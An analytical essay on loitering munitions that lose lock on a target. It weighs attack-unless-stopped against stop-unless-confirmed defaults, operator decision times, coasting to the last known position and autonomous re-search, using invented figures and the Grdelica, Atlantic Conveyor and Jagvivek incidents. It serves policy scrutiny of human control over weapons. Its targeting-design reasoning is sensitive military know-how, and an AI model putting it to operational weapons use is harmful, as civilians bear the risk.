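Other munitions have similar functions. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models and found that makers or analysts describe most of them as having a wave-off. They also quote IAI's claim that a Harop operator can abort an attack and attack again with the same munition. Being able to attack again probably makes operators more willing to use the wave-off, because an operator who would lose the munition by calling off a doubtful attack has a reason to let it continue.

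### When the operator doesn't answer

When the countdown for the operator's decision ends, a munition may either attack unless the operator has stopped it or abort unless the operator has confirmed the attack. The operator can see the same alert, video and countdown in both cases.

| What the operator does | Attack unless stopped | Stop unless confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders a stop in time** | The munition turns away. | The munition turns away. |
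| **Confirms in time** | The munition attacks. | The munition attacks. |
| **Does nothing** | The munition attacks. | The munition turns away. |
| **Answers too late** | The munition attacks, even if the answer was to stop. | The munition turns away, even if the answer was to attack. |

The defaults lead to different behavior only when the operator does not answer in time, so a demonstration with an attentive operator would not show which default a munition has. In combat, an operator might not answer because they are satisfied, undecided, wounded, busy or unaware of the alert, and the munition cannot distinguish between these cases.

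The invented alarm figures from earlier illustrate the trade-off. Out of 1,000 attacks, the alarm sounds in 140, and the track is wrong in 45 of those and good in 95. Suppose operators fail to answer one alarm in five, whether the track is good or wrong. Then 28 alarms go unanswered, 9 with a wrong track and 19 with a good one. If the munition attacks unless stopped, 9 munitions dive at something the operator did not choose, or at nothing. If it stops unless confirmed, 19 good attacks end unnecessarily. At about $94,000 per munition, that costs up to $1.8 million, and less if operators can recommit or recover the munitions.

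Giving up two good attacks to prevent one blind attack seems well worth it on a road that civilians use. It is less clearly right when a squad is under fire, or when the target is a lone vehicle in an empty desert, where a blind attack would probably hit only sand.

According to AeroVironment, the Switchblade uses both defaults at different stages. It does not attack until the operator completes the arming sequence, and after that it continues the attack unless the operator intervenes. This is reasonable while the lock holds, because the operator has approved the object that the munition is following. Once the munition loses that object, the approval no longer covers whatever is in front of it, so there is a good case for returning to the stricter default. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* reports a consistent rule in the 2012 version of the US directive, under which a weapon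 that asks the operator should do so before it continues the attack.

But the stricter default has a drawback that the calculation doesn't include. If the attack is lost when the countdown ends, the operator is under pressure to confirm. Someone who isn't sure which truck is which may tap the button just to keep the attack going, and the munition will respond as it would to any other confirmation. The pressure is weaker if the munition can circle and the operator knows there will be another chance.

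### Six seconds to answer

In the truck example, the munition loses lock 10 seconds before impact. It needs 3 seconds to turn away, and sending the alert and video to the operator and returning the command takes another second. That leaves the operator 6 seconds to notice the alert, look at the video and decide. If the lock fails at 120 metres, 4 seconds before impact, the operator has no time to decide.

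Real munitions can be faster than the 30 metres per second in the example. AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade 600*, gives a dash speed of at least 160 kilometres per hour, or about 44 metres per second. The table shows how much time the operator would have at each speed, assuming the same 4 seconds for turning and link delay.

| Distance at which the lock fails | Time to decide at 30 m/s | Time to decide at 44 m/s |
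|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 6.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 200 m | 2.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 150 m | 1.0 s | none |
| 120 m | none | none |

Even these figures overstate the operator's time to decide, because they count from the moment the munition loses the truck, and the operator learns of the loss only when the software declares it. With the average detection delays that Monroy Muñoz and colleagues measured, the operator's 6 seconds would shrink to about 5 at best and a tenth of a second at worst.

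If the operator takes one second to notice the alert and another to press the button, 4 of the 6 seconds remain. Looking at each of the four trucks for one second uses up the rest, leaving no time to check whether someone is walking out of the doorway. An operator who was already watching the truck closely will be quicker than one who had turned to another screen.

A munition that returns the decision to the operator therefore needs an automatic rule for late failures. Between 120 and 90 metres it can still turn away by itself, but an operator's order would arrive too late. A cautious designer would probably switch to self-abort well before the munition reaches 120 metres, since 2.7 seconds is hardly enough to tell similar trucks apart. The trend in weapon design is towards giving operators less time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade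 400 under LASSO program*, on a newer Switchblade model, describes engagement decisions in tactical strike systems as "increasingly compressed into seconds".

### What operators can assess in practice

A wave-off button gives the operator control only if the operator can tell when to press it. Bode and Watts argue that this depends on whether the operator can watch the video and knows enough about the situation to interpret it. Soldiers who launch small munitions from tubes are likely to be close to the fighting, and may be under fire when they need to watch the video.

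Bode and Watts also worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it. They draw on their earlier research into air defence, including incidents in the 2003 Iraq War when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. They think time pressure and automation bias reinforce each other, because an operator with a few seconds to respond has little chance to question what the software proposes. This seems plausible for a munition that has just lost its target, but it is an inference from other weapons.

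They also say that giving routine tasks to software can leave the operator with a smaller but harder job. While the lock holds, a Switchblade operator has little to do except watch. When it fails, the operator must suddenly know what the tracker was following, why it may have failed and what the munition will do next. Bode and Watts say that operators need a working understanding of the targeting software, including its known weaknesses. According to Air University, soldiers took a five-day course with the manufacturer before the Switchblade exercise and learned to set up, arm and program the munition. Training in those tasks might not cover how the tracker behaves in smoke.

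In a normal attack, the operator inspects the target before authorising the strike and decides separately, perhaps minutes later, whether to wave it off. If the munition loses lock during the dive, the operator must inspect the target again and decide whether to wave off the strike in the same few seconds.

Supervising several munitions makes this harder. WB Group, which makes the Warmate, claims that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten in a coordinated attack, but Bode and Watts warn that such an operator could quickly become overloaded. Using the invented alarm figures, if each munition has a 14% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of two or more alarms among ten munitions is about 42%. With the more sensitive setting, which triggers an alarm in a third of attacks, it is about 90%.

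Not all of those alarms would coincide, but with ten munitions diving together, they would come close together. If two came at once, the operator would have 3 seconds for each. The calculation also assumes that the alarms are independent, but a single cloud of smoke could hide several targets at once. If the munitions are set to attack unless stopped, those whose alarms the operator doesn't get to will strike.

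### The train at Grdelica

An attack in 1999 gives some idea of what a person controlling a weapon can do in the last seconds before impact. On 12 April, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia while a passenger train was crossing, and two bombs hit the train. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) counted at least ten dead and 15 injured. Human Rights Watch (2000) reported 20 civilian deaths.

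The weapon worked somewhat like a modern camera-guided munition. US officials told the New York Times that it was an AGM-130, according to Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000). Satellite guidance brings this bomb near the target, and an aircrew member can then steer it using video from the bomb.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, gave the official account the next day. According to Clark, the pilot was many miles away and concentrating on the aim point when he saw a flash of movement "with less than a second to go", too late to divert the bomb. In the video Clark played to reporters, the train seemed to appear suddenly.

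But the video was running at nearly three times its real speed, as the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau revealed months later. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reported that NATO blamed a software error, which it had discovered in October, and that it had kept the fast version on its website after that. A spokesman maintained that the pilot still could not have diverted the weapon when the train appeared.

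The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, quotes a calculation of the available time by a critic named Festerling. In the video, 2.3 seconds pass between the train's clear appearance and the impact, which would put the train's speed at 300 kilometres per hour. If the train was travelling at 100 kilometres per hour at most, the interval was at least 6.9 seconds. The ICTY committee considered a separate technical report by Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic of NATO's account, and concluded that even on his estimate the operator probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds.

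The corrected figure makes a last-second diversion conceivable, but not easy. If the bomb had needed the same 4 seconds for turning and link delay as the munition in the truck example, the operator would have had about 3 seconds to notice the train and decide. According to Clark, the pilot was looking at a five-inch screen. Wenz suggested that a second crew member was controlling the bomb, but the committee thought this made no difference, because either person would have been in a fast aircraft and probably doing several things at once. An operator on the ground has fewer distractions of that kind but may have others.

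The committee found that the crosshairs at Grdelica stayed on the bridge throughout, apart from a very slight shift in the last few seconds. The scene around the aim point changed, and the person in control failed to see this in time, perhaps because aiming took all of their attention. A loss-of-lock alert would at least prompt an operator to look again, but none would have sounded here because the aiming system didn't lose its target.

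The second bomb is harder to excuse. Clark said that the pilot circled back, believing he still had to destroy the bridge, and aimed at the opposite end from where the train had come in. Smoke and cloud then covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward into the new aim point. Wenz estimated that the bridge was only about 50 metres long, so the second aim point can't have been far from the train even before it slid.

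Amnesty International argues that the pilot knew the train was on the bridge and should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, and NATO never claimed that it was. It also argues that NATO could have sent an aircraft over the area to check for trains before the first attack. The ICTY committee was divided over whether the second attack was reckless, but it agreed that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

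The second attack resembles a recommit, although it used a new bomb. The pilot had time to reconsider, but on Clark's account he used it to find another way to hit the same bridge. More time helps only if the operator uses it to reconsider whether to attack. KERO's *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (2026) reports that a pilot near Kramatorsk, Ukraine, had 15 seconds to look at a cyclist, whom independent monitors identified as an unarmed young civilian, and attacked anyway. The crew at Shaddadi, by contrast, diverted their weapon.

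### Judging again or approving a suggestion

Suppose the smoke clears, the munition's software draws a box around one of the four trucks and prompts the operator to confirm it, and the operator taps the screen. Formally, a human has selected the target, but the software chose the truck and the operator may only have agreed.

The parts for such a system already exist. AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, advertises software that detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships, and the ability to wave off and attack again. The company's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order* (2026) lists this version among the munitions the Army is buying. AeroVironment doesn't explain whether the software would suggest a target after a loss of lock. If it did, it would suggest an object by its class, and all four trucks belong to the same class.

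The operator's answer counts as a fresh judgement only if they have some reason besides the box around the truck to think it is the right one. They may have followed it through a gap in the smoke, or its load may match the picture from when the target was designated. They must also have checked the surroundings again, because the first decision to attack depended on the road being empty. And they must be able to refuse, which is doubtful if they have two seconds left or expect to lose the munition by saying no.

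Asking an operator to confirm the target may prevent few mistakes, or none. Suppose, in another invented example, that the software suggests the right truck 70 times out of 100. An operator who always confirms will approve 30 wrong trucks, as many as the munition would have attacked without asking. An operator who rejects half of the wrong suggestions and a tenth of the right ones will approve 15 wrong trucks and 63 right ones. An army could measure how often operators catch wrong suggestions by inserting some into training exercises and counting how many are rejected. If operators reject hardly any, the confirmation step delays the attack and records a human approval but gives them little control over what the munition hits.

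Designers can make agreement less automatic by showing the video without a box and requiring the operator to mark the truck again. The operator then has to find the truck, which takes a few seconds. That time may not be available during a dive, so a fresh judgement is more realistic after a wave-off, while the munition circles.

The operator may also decide to attack one of the other three trucks. AeroVironment presents this as an advantage of recommitting, and it is acceptable in principle because a person is again choosing a particular object. But the operator can't rely on the assessment of the first truck and has to assess the new one and its surroundings from the beginning.

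## Continuing to the last known position

When an enemy radar switches off, Harpy abandons its dive and goes back to circling. The American HARM missile flies on to the place the last signal came from, according to StrategyPage's *HDAM Replacing HARM* (2006). Radar crews used to protect themselves by switching off, which is much less effective against a missile that keeps going. Coasting, or flying on without seeing the target, can also hit a truck that hides in smoke, if the truck stays where it is. If the truck drives off, the munition hits whatever is now in that place.

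### Steering without seeing the target

The simplest way to coast is to hold the last heading. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* explains that an autopilot can do this with very little automation, and that it can work against stationary targets. The article discusses two videos of Ukrainian drones that reportedly finished their attacks despite jamming. TWZ couldn't tell whether the drones were following their targets or just holding course.

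Some munitions may coast after losing their target even though nobody designed them to. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a sales paper for a more elaborate system, says that simple trackers use "fixed fly-straight" guidance and commit to an attack until impact or loss of track. It doesn't specify what happens after that, but a munition with no other instruction would probably continue in roughly the same direction.

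A more capable munition can store the truck's last position and fly there, or predict where the truck has gone. *Tracking the Unseen* uses a common prediction method, which assumes the target keeps its last speed and direction and widens the margin of error the longer the target stays hidden. This works well if the truck keeps driving along a straight road. But suppose the truck was moving at 10 metres per second when smoke hid it, and the munition aims 100 metres further along the road. If the truck stopped at once, the munition misses by 100 metres. If the truck immediately turned into a side road at a right angle and kept its speed, the munition misses by about 141 metres, compared with 100 metres if it had aimed at the last known position.

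### Bridging a gap or finishing blind

A truck that passes behind a lamppost disappears for a fraction of a second, then the munition detects it again and can correct its course, but a truck in thick smoke may stay hidden until impact. Both gaps start the same way, so the software cannot determine at the outset whether the target will reappear before impact. Designers can separate the two cases only by setting a time limit on coasting.

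Civilian research drones can bridge short gaps in tracking. *Eva-Tracker* (2026) describes a drone that follows a moving target and, when it loses sight of it, keeps flying relative to the target's predicted position until the target reappears. *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) tested a tiny drone that gets its position from a camera on a four-legged robot. When a person walking between the two blocked the camera's view, the drone flew on using its motion sensors. The camera lost the drone for more than half a second 36 times and found it again each time. The longest gap was 2.78 seconds, and a timer would have ordered an emergency landing after 4.5 seconds without position data.

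Coasting can be safer than accepting a doubtful measurement. In one of the same drone's flights behind a stepladder, the software mistook the ladder's distance for the drone's and pulled the drone 0.68 metres off course. Its typical drift while flying blind was about 0.22 metres. A munition has a harder task because it must predict the movements of a driver who can brake or turn at any moment.

Such predictions quickly become inaccurate. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) shows how the error grows. Tracking software estimates speed from the change in position between frames, so a small error in each position becomes an error in speed. The prediction then adds the speed error again for every frame without a sighting. By the paper's simplified formula, an uncertainty of one pixel in each position grows to about 14 pixels after ten frames, which is a third of a second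 at 30 frames per second. A pedestrian close to the camera in the videos used is about 50 pixels wide. Averaging over more frames reduces this error, but it can't predict a turn. Once a target has been hidden for 30 frames, or two seconds, *Tracking the Unseen* stops using the predicted position to recognise it when it returns.

### How far the truck can have gone

Convoy escorts faced a version of this problem in the Second World War. A burning ship showed them where the attacking submarine must have been, and they had to work out where it could be now. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001), in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, use the term "farthest-on circle" for the area the submarine could have reached. The circle's radius is the target's top speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting, so its area grows with the square of that time. They note that the same problem occurs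 on land, for example with a vehicle that has just launched a missile.

The table applies this to the invented truck, which can move at 10 metres per second, and to a person walking at 1.5 metres per second.

| Time without seeing the target | Distance the munition flies | Farthest the truck can be from its last position | Area the truck can be in | How much closer a walker can come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
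| 0.5 s | 15 m | 5 m | 79 m² | 0.8 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 20 m | 1,260 m² | 3 m |
| 5 s | 150 m | 50 m | 7,900 m² | 7.5 m |
| 10 s | 300 m | 100 m | 31,000 m² | 15 m |

Doubling the time since the munition lost its target doubles the radius of the circle the target could be in and quadruples the circle's area. A truck that stays parked will still be close to its last known position however long the munition flies without detecting it, but the munition can't check whether the truck has moved.

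A munition that continues to a moving truck's last known position will probably miss unless it lost the truck just before impact. Suppose the truck can travel at up to 10 metres per second and the warhead has to land within 5 metres of it to destroy it. Half a second after the munition loses the truck, the truck is still within 5 metres of its last known position. After 10 seconds it could be up to 100 metres away, and if it is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance, the chance of a hit is 1 in 400.

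If the truck has to stay on a straight road, it must be somewhere on a 200-metre stretch, and the chance of hitting it rises to 1 in 20. But the other three trucks may be using the road too. If all four are driving on that stretch, and each is equally likely to be anywhere on it, the munition has a 5% chance of hitting the designated truck and about a 14% chance of hitting at least one of the three that nobody assessed.

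People on foot move more slowly than vehicles, but they can walk into danger even if the truck is parked. Someone who was 20 metres away when the lock failed can be 5 metres away at impact. The operator may have approved the attack because that person was at a safe distance.

### From a chosen object to an unchosen place

Fire-and-forget munitions home in on "specific targets or aimpoints selected by human operators", according to the American think tank CNAS (2021). A coasting munition does neither if its target was moving, because it has lost the truck that the operator selected and is flying to an aimpoint that nobody selected. That aimpoint depends on when the smoke arrived. If the smoke had drifted across the road two seconds later, the aimpoint could have been 20 metres further on, outside a different building.

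In *Target profiles*, a paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, Moyes (2019) describes a process in which a weapon applies force at a specific time and place if its sensor data meet certain conditions. A munition locked onto a truck keeps checking that something resembling the truck is in front of it. Once it loses the lock and coasts to the last known position, it no longer makes this check. It still strikes at a specific time and place, but it does so whether the truck, a bus or nothing is there.

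Flying to the truck's predicted position can take the munition even further from what the operator chose. The truck was at its last known position, and the operator may have seen that place on the video. But the truck may never reach the predicted position, which may be a stretch of road that the operator never looked at.

### The comparison with shells and satellite-guided bombs

Armies have always used weapons that can't detect what they are about to hit. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed that a commander must be able to notice changes in the target area and that there must be a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reply that before modern guided weapons, nobody could recall a projectile once it was launched. They argue that a standard warfare has rarely or never met does little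 to explain what is new about autonomy.

The strongest defence of coasting to the target's last known position is that artillery shells and satellite-guided bombs also fly to a place without seeing it. If those weapons are acceptable, it is hard to see why a munition shouldn't do the same for the last few seconds of its flight. A munition that searched again might also lock on to a similar truck parked 60 metres from the aimpoint, which a coasting munition can't do because it doesn't select a new target by appearance.

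People who fire a shell at a known position or drop a satellite-guided bomb choose when and where it will strike, so they can find out beforehand what stands there and who might be nearby. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) is about attacks whose planners do not specify the time and place at which force will be used. An operator who designates a moving truck does not specify them, because the munition is supposed to follow the truck wherever it goes.

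Horowitz and Scharre's own standard supports this reply. They think people can control a fire-and-forget weapon because trained users understand how it behaves and know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. An operator who knows that the munition will coast and designates a truck in an empty desert could meet that standard, but one who has looked only at the 20 metres of road around a moving truck probably couldn't, since the munition may come down 100 metres away.

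When the older HARM missile lost a radar's signal, it flew to wherever its sensor had last picked it up. StrategyPage describes an upgraded version that can also fly to a location found by a satellite, aircraft or drone. Neither version detects the radar at the end of its flight, but with the upgrade someone can examine the location before launch. A Raytheon executive quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine claimed that another upgrade "controls where the missile can and cannot fly". If that works as he says, users can also keep the missile out of chosen areas.

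A place chosen beforehand can still be the wrong one. In May 1999, as *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* recounts, a US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb. Three journalists died and more than 20 people were injured. The bomb flew to the coordinates its planners had given it, but those planners had an opportunity to check the building and can be asked why they got it wrong. Nobody has that opportunity when a munition coasts to a place that nobody looked at, such as a bus stop.

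The comparison is also weak because a shell can't turn back. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that, for most of the history of long-range weapons, people regarded it as terrible but not immoral if the situation changed while a shot was in the air, because those who fired had acted as well as they could. But the paper then considers a projectile that could abort when a child walks into the targeted building, and says that preventing the harm "seems just". A munition that loses its lock 300 metres from the truck still has 7 seconds in which it can turn away. If it coasts to impact, it does so because someone chose that rule over an abort. Only a munition that loses its lock after the last abort point is, like a shell, unable to turn back.

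### When coasting keeps the operator's choice

After a short gap in tracking, a munition that continues to the last known position is usually still heading for the chosen truck. In a fraction of a second the truck can't get far, the scene around it barely changes, and another truck rarely has time to take its place. A tightly spaced convoy is an exception, because after a second one truck can be where the truck ahead of it was.

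Over a longer gap in tracking, coasting preserves the original choice of target only if the target stays where it is. A bridge or bunker will, and so will a parked truck until someone drives it away. If the truck was moving, the munition is no longer attacking the designated object after only a few seconds, though it may still hit the truck by luck.

The surroundings also have to stay empty, and a fixed target doesn't ensure that. At Grdelica the target was a bridge, but the train still arrived. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites researchers who consider it an open question how long an operator's assessment of the scene remains valid after someone activates an autonomous weapon. An assessment made 10 seconds ago is clearly more likely to hold in a desert than in a market.

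A human can still stop the attack only if the radio link works. The operator then has the same 6 seconds to decide as under the "ask the operator" option, but may see nothing except smoke. A coasting munition attacks unless someone stops it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator can't decide.

A strict limit on how long the munition may coast would deal with much of this. Before approving the attack, the operator would need to judge everywhere the munition might come down, as a gunner does. For a truck that could drive in any direction, a 2-second limit would reduce that area from the three hectares of a 10-second coast to about 1,260 square metres, which fits comfortably on a screen. The limit has to expire before the last abort point, and the munition then needs another rule, such as aborting, asking the operator or looking for the truck again.

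## Searching again and locking on without the operator

A munition that coasts to the truck's last known position does not use what its camera sees on the way. If the smoke clears after four seconds and the truck is in plain view 40 metres down the road, the munition still flies to the empty spot. A munition that searches again would look for the truck, lock on and hit it without asking the operator. It could also find one of the other three trucks and hit that instead.

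### From a lost track to a new lock

The munition first widens its view by zooming out, turning its camera or climbing. If the view becomes twice as wide, the truck covers half as many pixels across and about a quarter as many in total, so the software has less detail to recognise it by.

The software then compares each object in view with a stored description of the target. The description might be a set of pictures from before the loss, a general model of what trucks look like or the signature of a type of radar. The software scores each object and accepts it if the score passes a threshold. If several objects pass, it needs another rule, such as taking the one with the highest score or the first one found. The munition then steers at the accepted object as it did at the one the operator marked.

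A diving munition usually has to search while it coasts, so the search must be short. In the truck example, it has 7 seconds between losing lock and its last abort point, and it needs part of that time to turn if the truck has moved to one side.

### Looking for this truck, any truck or anything on a list

The kind of search most faithful to the operator's choice looks for the same individual object. FLIR advertises a technique called re-identification, which combines an object's texture, shape and heat pattern into a description of that particular object. A torn canopy or an unusually hot engine could then distinguish the chosen truck from others of its model. But the description can only include what the munition saw before it lost the target. If it saw the truck from behind for a few seconds and the truck then turned a corner, the description won't cover most of what it sees next. Even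 a better description won't separate two trucks that look the same.

Searching for any object of the same kind is easier than finding the original target, because developers can train the software to recognize trucks, for example, before the attack. The software on the Switchblade 600 Block 2 sorts objects into classes, though AeroVironment doesn't claim that the munition uses them to find a lost target. If a munition did search this way, using a class as broad as "vehicle", it could lock on to a bus.

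The loosest search accepts any target on a list, as Harpy does with radars. The Mini Harpy, a newer and smaller version, carries both a radar-signal sensor and a camera. Watts and Bode quote a manager at its maker who said it was designed for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. They also cite a report that it can choose targets entirely by itself when homing in on a radar, but needs a human to guide it when using the camera against a target that gives off no signal. That division seems sensible, because an air-defence radar's signal is fairly good evidence of what is producing it, but it is hard to tell from a truck's shape who owns it or who is inside.

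A target list can also include specific objects. If the users of a Harpy NG choose one particular radar as its secondary target, a person has still chosen that target, though possibly hours before the attack.

### The same track number on a different truck

Tracking software usually gives each object it follows a number. At 30 frames per second, a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels about 33 centimetres between frames, so its position in one frame almost completely overlaps its position in the next. The software is therefore unlikely to give the truck's number to another object unless a vehicle crosses in front of it.

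After a gap of 5 seconds, the truck could be anywhere within 50 metres of where it was last seen. The software now gives the number 7 to whatever looks enough like the stored description, which FLIR calls "persistent target identity". This match is based on appearance, because the software no longer has an unbroken track to show that it is the same truck.

If only one truck within reach fits the target's description, accepting it amounts to finding the original truck. But if the description is "military truck" and four trucks fit, the software picks one, and it may be one the operator never assessed. That choice is a new target selection, even if the software records it under the original target's number.

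The software is searching for the truck the operator chose, but locking on to a truck involves a new decision about whether it is the same one. Similarly, a police officer who loses a suspect in a crowd and arrests the next man in a similar coat is still trying to find the original suspect, but has made a fresh decision about who the second man is and has to answer for it separately.

If the screen shows the same box and number before and after the gap in tracking, an operator who looked away for a few seconds has no sign that the software has selected a target.

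### How often the match is the right truck

Suppose the designated truck is visible with probability 0.6 when the munition searches, because smoke may still cover it, and the software accepts it 90% of the time when it is visible. The munition then accepts the right truck in 54% of searches (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). The other three trucks are all in view, and the software wrongly accepts each with probability 0.1, which adds an average of 0.3 wrong matches per search. Of the average 0.84 matches per search, 0.54 are right, or 64%.

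The software accepts nine in ten right trucks and rejects nine in ten wrong ones. The share is still low because three wrong trucks are in view and the right one is often hidden. The next table changes only the number of similar trucks nearby.

| Similar trucks in the search area | Right matches per 100 searches | Wrong matches per 100 searches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
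| 0 | 54 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 54 | 10 | 84% |
| 3 | 54 | 30 | 64% |
| 10 | 54 | 100 | 35% |

In this example, every match is the right truck because there are no lookalikes nearby, though real software might still accept a bus or a shed. A maker could therefore test a munition against a single truck in an empty field, report that it never locked on to the wrong one, and sell it to an army that uses it in a vehicle park, where it could mistake another truck for the target.

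A munition strikes only once, even if its software accepts several trucks as matches. If the software's errors are independent, about 66 of 100 searches produce at least one match. In 39 of those 66, the software accepts only the right truck, in 12 it accepts only wrong trucks, and in 15 it accepts both. The share of strikes that hit the right truck is 81% if the software always picks the right truck when it accepts both, and 59% if it always picks a wrong one, as it would if it took the first match and always came across a lookalike first.

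The software does worst when smoke or a wall still hides the designated truck. It then has a 27% chance of accepting at least one of the other three trucks. Choosing the highest-scoring match doesn't help, because every candidate is wrong.

### Limits that tie the search to the original choice

Designers can limit where the munition looks, for how long, how many times it tries and how closely an object must match.

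The software can use the truck's top speed to limit the search area. If that speed is 10 metres per second, the truck is at most 20 metres from its last known position two seconds after the loss, so the software can reject a truck 60 metres away however similar it looks. This rules out lookalikes beyond the limit without rejecting the right truck, provided the assumed top speed is correct. The limit becomes less useful with time, because after 10 seconds it is 100 metres and may cover the whole vehicle park. A fixed boundary drawn on a map before launch has the different advantage that a person can check what is inside it.

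A time limit on the search keeps the search area small and the operator's judgement of the scene recent. It has to run out before the last abort point so that a munition that has found nothing can still turn away.

Each additional look raises the chance that the munition will accept a wrong target, and if it keeps looking until something passes, it will eventually accept something. With the designated truck hidden, one look gives a 27% chance of accepting a wrong truck, and three looks give a 61% chance if each look is independent. The real figure for three looks is probably between the two, because a truck that scored badly once will tend to score badly again from a similar angle.

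A stricter match threshold reduces wrong matches but misses the right target more often. Suppose the software now accepts the designated truck 70% of the time when it is visible, and each lookalike only 2% of the time. In 100 searches it makes 42 right matches and 6 wrong ones. The share of right matches rises from 64% to 88%, but the munition loses 12 chances to hit the right truck. If the trucks are identical, a stricter threshold rejects the right one and the wrong ones at about the same rate.

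Together these limits can be tight enough that only the designated truck could meet them, in which case the search keeps to the target the operator chose. Whether they are tight enough depends on what else is near the truck, which someone has to know before the attack. Limits that work on a desert road may be far too loose in a town.

### Finding the first target in flight

Anti-ship missiles searched for targets on their own long before small drones carried cameras. Many use lock-on after launch, in which the missile first finds its target in flight. The launching aircraft gives the missile a position, and the missile flies most of the way there with its radar off. Near the end it turns the radar on, searches an area and steers at a ship that matches its target criteria. The crew can therefore fire from a great distance and turn back, and the search compensates for the target's movement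 during the flight.

Such a missile is searching for the first time rather than searching again after losing a lock, but in both cases it accepts an object that no human has looked at through its sensor. US policy can still class it as semi-autonomous if its users take measures to keep other objects out of the search area. Two accidents involving such missiles show what happens when another ship is in that area.

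### The Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets, French-built anti-ship missiles, at a British naval force that included the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship the British were using to carry helicopters and equipment for a forward airstrip. Twelve people died, including the ship's master, according to the official British despatch in The Gazette. The crew abandoned ship an hour after the attack.

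The clearest official account of the missiles' behaviour is a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1983). An MP had asked about a rear admiral who reportedly told journalists that missiles aimed at Hermes were deflected into the Atlantic Conveyor. The minister, Peter Blaker, replied that the Argentines had fired at the carrier group as a whole. He said the British ships had taken standard protective measures, including firing chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and looks like a ship to a missile. The missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area.

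Blaker didn't mention an earlier lock. On his account, the missiles searched, found no warship and accepted a merchant ship, which would be a wrong first lock. In another account, they locked on to something else first, lost it and searched again. Gordon Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the Atlantic Conveyor, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, declassified papers and letters from witnesses in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* He summarises a secret Ministry of Defence briefing for Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, which concluded a week after the attack that chaff from the frigate Ambuscade had drawn the missiles away from the frigate, and that they then homed in on the Atlantic Conveyor.

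In Brooks's version, the missiles flew at about 10 miles a minute and turned on their radars some 5 miles from the target's expected position, about 30 seconds before they would reach it. He thinks they probably locked on briefly to chaff from Ambuscade or Hermes. After passing through Ambuscade's chaff, they had to search again, with Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor both ahead of them. A lookout on Hermes saw a missile coming straight at the carrier before it turned aside and hit the Atlantic Conveyor. This fits a second search, but nobody could observe what the missiles' radars were following.

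Even the intended target is uncertain. HMS Hermes reported that evening that the Argentines had fired at her, according to the summary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MOD sitrep from HMS Hermes*. Brooks agrees, because the pilots reported choosing the largest of three ships on their radar. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British force, thought they had probably fired at Ambuscade. The Royal Navy (2021) writes only that the Argentines hoped to hit a carrier.

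Whichever account is right, the missiles were searching for a kind of target. In *The Exocet Threat*, on his website, Brooks reports that technical experts understood French technicians to have helped set the missiles to search mainly for carrier-sized ships. A large container ship can match that description, but how closely depends on which way it is facing. The ship was supposed to turn her stern towards the missiles, which would have made her appear smaller on their radars, but an order from Hermes turned her side-on. Brooks suspects that someone meant "turn 40 degrees to port" but radioed "turn to port, onto course 040". If he is right, that mistake helped determine which ship the missiles locked on to.

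The Argentines had not set out to hit this ship, but it was carrying military supplies, and the commander of the British land forces called its destruction the most serious loss of the war.

### The Jagvivek, 1988

The second accident happened on 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii. An American F/A-18 jet from the carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at an old hulk that the Navy was using as a target. The missile, which carried no explosive, instead struck the Jagvivek, an Indian merchant ship bound for Singapore. It tore into the structure above the deck and killed a 36-year-old crewman.

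According to a Navy statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the jet fired the missile so near the freighter's route that it homed in on her instead of the hulk. In a shorter Los Angeles Times report, *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*, the Navy said the guidance system locked on to the freighter, the Jagvivek. A Navy spokesman also described the missile as "diverted", which could suggest that it followed the hulk first. But the Navy doesn't mention an earlier lock on the hulk in any of these statements, so the most natural reading is that the missile found the wrong ship when it first searched.

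Both ships were beyond visual range at launch. The Navy gave the Harpoon's speed as 684 miles per hour and its nominal range as 65 miles, so a shot at full range would take nearly six minutes. Safety depended on keeping other ships out of the missile's way. The Navy had announced the area's closure four days earlier and broadcast radio warnings, and the spokesman said a thorough check for other ships before firing was standard practice.

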